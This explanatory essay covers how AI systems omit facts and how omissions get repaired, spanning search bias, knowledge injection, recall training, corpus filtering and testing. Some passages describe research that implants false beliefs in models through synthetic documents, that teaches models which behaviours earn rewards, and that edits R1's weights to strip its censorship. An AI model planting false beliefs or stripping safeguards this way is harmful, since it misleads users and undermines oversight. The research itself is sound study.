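*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested public search systems on 168 debate questions in August 2025, including "deep research" modes, which run many searches and write long reports. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement on each side. This standard is lenient, and the misleading drug answer would pass it. Even so, GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers to 55% of the questions, and Microsoft's Copilot Think Deeper gave them to 95%.

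Using more sources didn't prevent one-sided answers. YouChat's deep research mode listed an average of 57 sources and Perplexity's listed 8, but both gave one-sided answers 63% of the time. The wording of the questions probably contributed, since some, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", invite reasons for only one side. A system could reduce this effect by also searching for the opposite question.

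The choice of search system also affects which sources are found. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared systems on 11,000 real Google queries. The overlap it reports implies that GPT-4o mini's search mode and ordinary Google results shared only about 40 of their 100 most-cited sites. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that four AI search engines concentrated their citations on some sites, with a Gini index of 0.68 (0 means every site is cited equally, and values near 1 mean a few sites receive nearly all the citations). *SourceBench* (2026) found that one search tool returned more biased sources than another, and that AI search systems turned up good sources missing from the first five pages of Google results. Combining search systems may therefore fill some gaps, unless their collections all lack the same material.

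A model may also retrieve a source and then make little use of it. Huang and colleagues found that AI summaries underrepresented the negatively framed sources among those they cited. GPT-4o mini also used tentative language, such as "perhaps", 40% less with search turned on. A model could therefore find a report of a failed trial and still give a confident, favorable answer. The models tested were older and answered mostly factual questions, so the size of the effect may differ in current systems.

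### How revision can go wrong

Added facts can make an answer too long to be useful. GPT-5's deep research mode averaged 142 statements per answer in the DeepTRACE tests, and a reader might stop long before reaching an added fact, such as a sixth failed trial. Stating the overall result first and cutting minor details would help more than adding every available fact.

Giving both sides equal space can also mislead readers. Yang, Dong and colleagues designed their two-against-two rule for questions with no accepted answer. If 19 of a drug's 20 trials failed, describing two successes and two failures would require inventing a success, and describing one of each would suggest a success rate of 50% instead of 5%. The revised answer should reflect the balance of the evidence.

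People filling gaps in AI drafts can leave other problems in place or add new ones. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), beginners edited AI-drafted descriptions of films. One added the missing detail that Rapunzel was hiding but kept the draft's vague "the woman" instead of naming her. Others added details that the video didn't support.

Automatic correction can also introduce errors. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested a system that rewrote claims until a verifier stopped rejecting them. Of the rejected claims left in the final answers, 49 were real errors, and the corrections had introduced 17 of these. In 15 cases, the verifier wrongly rejected a correct claim and the system rewrote it into an error. A revision's score should therefore count new errors separately from corrected ones.

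The system also weakened 11 medically defensible claims because the guidelines it searched didn't support them. Correcting an answer against an incomplete source can therefore create an omission. For example, a system with only the five surviving drug reports might remove the other five trials from an accurate answer. To avoid this, a verifier should distinguish claims that its sources contradict from claims that they don't mention, and check another source before removing an unmentioned claim.

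## Correcting omissions in the model and checking the repair

Correcting answers one at a time requires supplying the missing trial reports whenever a user asks about the drug. Correcting the model can improve every later answer, including answers to questions nobody anticipated, but further training can also damage unrelated knowledge and abilities.

The remedy depends on the diagnosis.

| Why the fact is missing | Remedy | What to avoid |
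|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | Add text that states it | Recall training, which has no stored answer to strengthen |
| Unrecalled | Reward the model for producing correct answers from memory | Assuming that the model needs new data |
| Withheld | Change the post-training or the instructions | Adding text about facts the model already has |

If a model has all three problems, it makes sense to add text first, then train recall, and change post-training last. Recall training needs knowledge that the model already has, and training on new text can disturb habits that the model learned in post-training.

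### How often a fact must appear

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How to inject knowledge efficiently?*, trained models of 137 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch. They removed passages containing any of 28,108 simple facts, such as the material of a bottle, and then inserted each fact as a short sentence between 10 and 10,000 times. The models retained more facts as the number of insertions rose, up to a point. Beyond it retention fell, and eventually the models did worse than with no insertions at all. The researchers described this curve with

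P(F) = a · F^b · e^(−cF),

where P is the share of facts retained, F is the number of insertions per fact, and a, b and c are constants estimated from the results. The first factor involving F rises with repetition and the second falls. The slope is

dP/dF = a · F^(b−1) · e^(−cF) · (b − cF),

which is zero at F = b/c. If b were 0.1 and c were 0.0005, for example, the best number of insertions would be 200. Larger models retained more but peaked at fewer insertions. Models trained on more text needed more insertions, probably because each fact was spread more thinly.

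These results don't show how many times a single fact can safely be repeated, because Lv and colleagues repeated all 28,108 facts together. At 10,000 insertions each, that makes 281 million sentences, or about 5% of the 58-billion-token corpus at roughly ten tokens per sentence. The collapse may therefore reflect the total amount of repetitive text as much as the repetition of any one fact. The formula also gives zero retention for zero insertions, although guessing among the test's four options would score about 25%, so it is useful mainly near the peak.

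### Why varied text helps

Lv and colleagues found that ten sentence templates worked little better than one, except in very small models. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, found a much larger benefit from variety. For each rewriting method, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4 billion words of text generated from Wikipedia pages that answer a set of SimpleQA questions.

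| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No further training | 7% |
| Original pages, repeated | 16% |
| Paraphrases | 26% |
| Generated questions and answers | 48% |
| Varied study material | 66% |

To produce the study material, a model proposed ways to learn each page, such as making a timeline or linking a fact to something familiar, then wrote text for each way. The model trained on this material scored the same as the original model did with the relevant pages in its prompt.

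The two studies probably disagree because they varied and tested different things. A new template only rewords one sentence, while a timeline connects a fact to others. The models in the template study also only had to prefer the right option out of four, whereas Llama had to produce the answer. Repetition may be enough for a model to recognize the right answer, but variety may help more when it has to recall the answer itself.

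Training a model on missing facts can take a lot of text. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained models on stories they hadn't seen, using equal amounts of rewritten documents and generated questions. Accuracy kept rising with this mixture after it had leveled off with either kind alone. The researchers estimated that to match retrieval, a 14-billion-parameter model would need 102 times as much synthetic text as source text, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model 813 times as much. If the five missing drug reports contained 15,000 words, the larger model would need about 1.5 million words and the smaller one about 12 million. Both estimates are rough because they extrapolate well beyond the amounts of text used in that comparison. Retrieval may take less work for a few facts, and it can also be combined with training. The trained models with retrieval were 9.1% more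 accurate than retrieval alone.

### When rewriting loses the facts again

A model that rewrites documents can leave out the facts that the repair was meant to restore. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, checked the output of two standard rewriting methods against Wikipedia articles. One method's output contained 73% of the sampled facts and the other's 77%. For documents with at least 100 facts, the figures fell to 61% and 67%. The methods often dropped minor people and places, rows of tables and exact dates. A table of trial results is therefore at particular risk, because a rewriter might keep the headline about a success and lose the rows reporting failures.

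Wang and colleagues instead extracted each fact, checked it against the source and generated text about it. This raised coverage to 85%. They then continued pretraining a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. On questions about subjects with 100 to 1,000 page views a month, accuracy rose from 11.6% to 20.6%, compared with 14.7% for the first standard method. Accuracy barely changed for the most popular subjects. With the amount of training held constant, covering all the facts worked better than covering half of them more often, and several questions per fact worked better than one. These comparisons don't show that the model learned every fact in the text.

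*Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) found that rewriting Portuguese text helped most when the original was already good, and could slightly hurt performance on general knowledge. But in *Recycling the Web* (2025), adding rewritten pages raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on knowledge tests from 51.3% to 54.3%.

Developers can also overcorrect. If they wrote 100 versions of each missing drug report but left the surviving reports alone, the corpus would contain four favorable documents and 501 unfavorable ones, which is far more lopsided than the original 4:6 ratio. Rewriting all ten reports equally often would preserve that ratio. The less common account still needs enough documents, since the ElephantBench results linked its frequency to more complete answers.

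### Training a model to recall what it knows

Reinforcement learning can improve recall without teaching the missing facts. In this kind of training, a model tries many answers and a reward makes the successful ones more likely. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters for correct short answers given without written reasoning. They removed test questions that covered the same facts as the training questions. Accuracy rose by about 27% on average relative to the starting scores. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on questions from Google searches rose from 30% to 46%.

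The researchers had sampled 128 answers to each question before training. Among questions the models initially got wrong, training repaired about 52% of those with 9 to 16 correct samples, but only 6–13% of those with none. Some of the repairs in the group with none may have been lucky guesses, but they also show why 128 failures don't prove that a model lacks a fact. With 256 attempts, the original models could usually produce the answers that training had made more likely.

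Recall training brought almost no improvement on SimpleQA, where the models rarely produced a correct answer to reward. Prompting a model to reason isn't a good substitute for this training. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt of models that already reason improved recall by only 0.8% on average.

Yang and colleagues rewarded single correct answers, so their results don't show that a model will give a second account unprompted. A model asked whether the drug works could earn the reward by describing only a successful trial. To repair an omission, developers should reward answers that cover both the successes and the failures, and deduct points for invented trials.

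### Retraining censored models

When post-training has taught a model to withhold facts, changing that training may lead the model to state them. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to DeepSeek-R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that R1 censors. V3 gave evasive answers favorable to China to 12.9% of them and refused 0.5%. This suggests that much of R1's censorship came from later training. But the prompts were chosen because R1 censored them, so almost any other model would look more open by comparison. An answer counted in neither group can also leave out important facts.

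Because R1's weights are public, outsiders can change them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes independent groups that altered R1's censorship without training a model from scratch. One approach identifies the parameters most associated with censorship and edits or removes them. Its developers report that the resulting model answers politically sensitive questions without refusing and largely keeps its benchmark scores.

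That report comes from the people who made the change, and a lack of refusals is only weak evidence that a model's answers are complete. Successive Qwen models refused less often but gave more answers with official framing. There is better evidence for the general honesty training described earlier, because Casademunt and colleagues checked specific facts before and after it.

An independent test of a retrained R1 should score the original and retrained versions against the same reference set, in Chinese and English, and include ordinary questions to check whether retraining damaged other abilities. A third version, trained for the same length of time on unrelated conversations, would show how much of the change came from further training of any kind. Testers should also run the models on their own computers, because a website may add a filter that isn't in the weights.

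### Filtering out the dominant account

Developers can also try to restore balance by removing text from the overrepresented side. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) did this for a 30-billion-parameter model that covers 34 European languages. They first removed websites listed as disinformation sources, including Russian state outlets under European Union sanctions. They regard this step as a legal obligation.

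For their second filter, they used software to sort the remaining Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary, and removed groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT topics. This took out about 5% of the Russian documents.

They argue that leaving the Russian text untouched would not be neutral, because Russian law had already restricted what people could publish. Since March 2022, public opposition to the war in Ukraine has carried a prison sentence of up to 15 years, and a law of December 2022 expanded restrictions on speech about LGBT rights. Russian-language pages on these subjects therefore overrepresent the state's position, and a model that learns from them may treat enforced agreement as public opinion. The text in the corpus's other languages comes from countries where people can publish a wider range of views.

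Bergmanis and colleagues measured the share of documents removed and the finished model's general language skills. The filter's effect on the model's beliefs is unknown because they did not train a version without the filter, which would have been very expensive, or test for political bias or surviving propaganda. They acknowledge that the model may still repeat propaganda and that they may have lost social and cultural detail from sources such as forums.

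One objection to the filter is that it tries to correct one selection by making another. Because it selects by topic rather than viewpoint, it may remove a banned Russian journalist's report along with the state's version. The selection formula can be used to calculate the effect in an invented example where the filter removes 90% of the Russian documents on a topic, while other languages supply 100 documents that support the government and 500 that criticize it.

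| Documents | Supportive | Critical | Supportive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian, before filtering | 950 | 50 | 95% |
| Russian, after filtering | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| All languages, before filtering | 1,050 | 550 | 66% |
| All languages, after filtering | 195 | 505 | 28% |

The filter changes the balance across languages but not within Russian. It helps Russian-speaking users only if the model applies in Russian what it learned in other languages, and the English–Persian experiment showed that such transfer can be limited. Adding Russian-language reporting by exiled journalists would address the imbalance within Russian more directly. Developers could compare the two remedies by training small models on each corpus and on a control corpus with text removed at random.

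### Five checks on a repair

A model can correctly answer the questions it practiced without gaining knowledge it can use. People who haven't seen the repair text should therefore write the tests, which should cover at least five things.

| Check | Example for the drug | What a failure may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen phrasing | "How often did this treatment disappoint?" | The model learned particular wordings |
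| Another language | The same question in Persian | The fact hasn't carried over |
| Related facts | Estimate the number of patients treated without benefit | The fact is isolated from other knowledge |
| Unrelated abilities | Arithmetic, and questions about other drugs | Training caused damage |
| A decision | Advise a hospital on whether to stock the drug | The model states the fact but doesn't use it |

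The comparison needs a control model given the same amount of training on text that lacks the restored facts, because retraining alone can change answers, as the repeated runs in *Rewriting History* showed. Wang and colleagues found that adding their fact-based text raised the average on 12 general tests by 1.1 points, but five of the 12 scores fell, so the average alone can't rule out damage. If training causes damage, mixing in more ordinary pretraining text can help. Lin and colleagues found that this restored performance on a general test and improved recall of the facts they were teaching.

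### Testing how deeply a model holds a belief

The belief-depth tests that Slocum and colleagues designed for implanted false claims include several of these checks. They test whether a model uses a claim in related tasks and maintains it when challenged, and they examine the model's internal activity.

In one study, researchers implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using three methods: a persuasive instruction in the prompt, a direct edit to the weights, and further training on 40,000 generated documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The edited models largely failed to use the claims in related tasks. The prompted models used them but often gave them up when challenged. The models trained on documents did well on both tests, unless a claim contradicted basic knowledge. The variety of the documents was a main reason the claims carried over to new tasks.

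In one challenge, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. A model that has properly learned about the six failed trials should likewise maintain that they failed when a user insists that the drug always works, but it should change its answer if the user produces better evidence.

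Success with one set of documents doesn't guarantee it with another. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) used a similar method to teach models which behaviors earn rewards. In early experiments, the models reliably stated the belief when asked but often failed to apply it in tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapts the tests and adds one for whether the implanted belief changes how a model judges examples of its own behavior.

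### Right answers and wrong decisions

In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (October 2026), Tian and Rizoiu measured the gap between stating a fact and acting on it. They trained one copy of a model on false statements, such as that Berlin is the capital of France, and a matched copy on the true versions. Each copy then answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether a group of cities contained a country's capital. A fixed program used the answers to choose one of eight cities, and could tolerate one wrong answer.

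After training on 1,000 false statements per country, the eight models tested preferred the false capital on 96–100% of direct questions. But the program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with these models than with the truthfully trained copies. Direct questions can therefore exaggerate how much the false training affects decisions.

The direct test can also miss an effect. After training on 500 false statements, two small Qwen models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. But those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the smaller model switched from the true capital to the false one, and 12 of 18 for the larger model. Two truthfully trained copies differed in this way in an average of only about 3 games for the smaller model and 1.5 for the larger. The smaller model's preference for the truth had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 on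 a log-probability scale, so it still passed the direct test, but only barely. An investigator should record the size of a preference as well as its direction.

Correction didn't always restore decisions. In one experiment, further training on true statements brought a model's preference for the true capitals back to 96–100%, but a program that used the model's answers to make choices in a game was right only 10.8% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. The model had mostly stopped giving useful answers about groups of cities, rather than continuing to favor the false capital. A truthfully trained model that received the same correction reached 88.4%. When the original training had included false statements alongside true ones instead of replacing them, game accuracy after correction was 82.7%. The severe failure comes from three runs of one model, so it can't show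 how often repairs fail, but it is a reason to test decisions after a repair.

Tian and Rizoiu also show why tests of unrelated abilities need a control. After training on falsehoods about capitals, a 9-billion-parameter model scored 4.4 points lower than before on a broad knowledge test, but only 0.3 points lower than a copy trained on the truth. Almost all of the loss came from the extra training rather than the falsehoods.

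The belief-depth tests and the capital game both come from studies in which researchers inserted false statements, and neither study repaired an omission. Restoring a fact may be easier when the model has no competing belief. But a model trained on only one of six failed trials may already hold the belief that the drug works, and adding the other five could change its answer about the number of trials without changing its advice.

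### Who decides what to restore

Some omissions should stay. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out hazardous biology with little effect on other subjects, which is reasonable if it makes weapons harder to build. A private person's address is of little value to most users, and revealing it can put that person in danger. Publishers also have an interest in controlling who may use their work. As Bergmanis and colleagues explain, European Union law lets companies mine text unless the rights holder has opted out in a machine-readable form, and the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting those opt-outs. A developer who wants the missing facts can pay for a license or look for another source.

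None of these reasons prevents a developer from disclosing the kinds of text removed, the rule used to remove it, the share lost in each language, and any tests of the effect. Users can then allow for a known gap, much as they allow for a model's cutoff date. When a model withholds a fact it knows, its answer can include a notice that something has been left out.

Publishing a detailed list of filtered documents could direct an attacker to dangerous material or expose the people whose details the developer meant to protect. In those cases, the developer could publish the categories and totals and let an independent auditor inspect the full list. TildeOpen's public account of its filter's topics, method and 5% removal rate already gives outsiders enough information to question the filter. The account is incomplete, however, because TildeOpen's developers relied on the compilers of existing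 datasets to check publishers' opt-outs.

Restoring omitted material also requires choosing what to include. A developer who adds only the failed drug trials is selecting by result, even if the aim is to correct an earlier selection. It is safer to choose a rule before looking at the results, such as including every registered trial, and to let people outside the company propose sources. For a political dispute, there is no register of everything that belongs in the record, so the developer should publish the rule and the objections to it.
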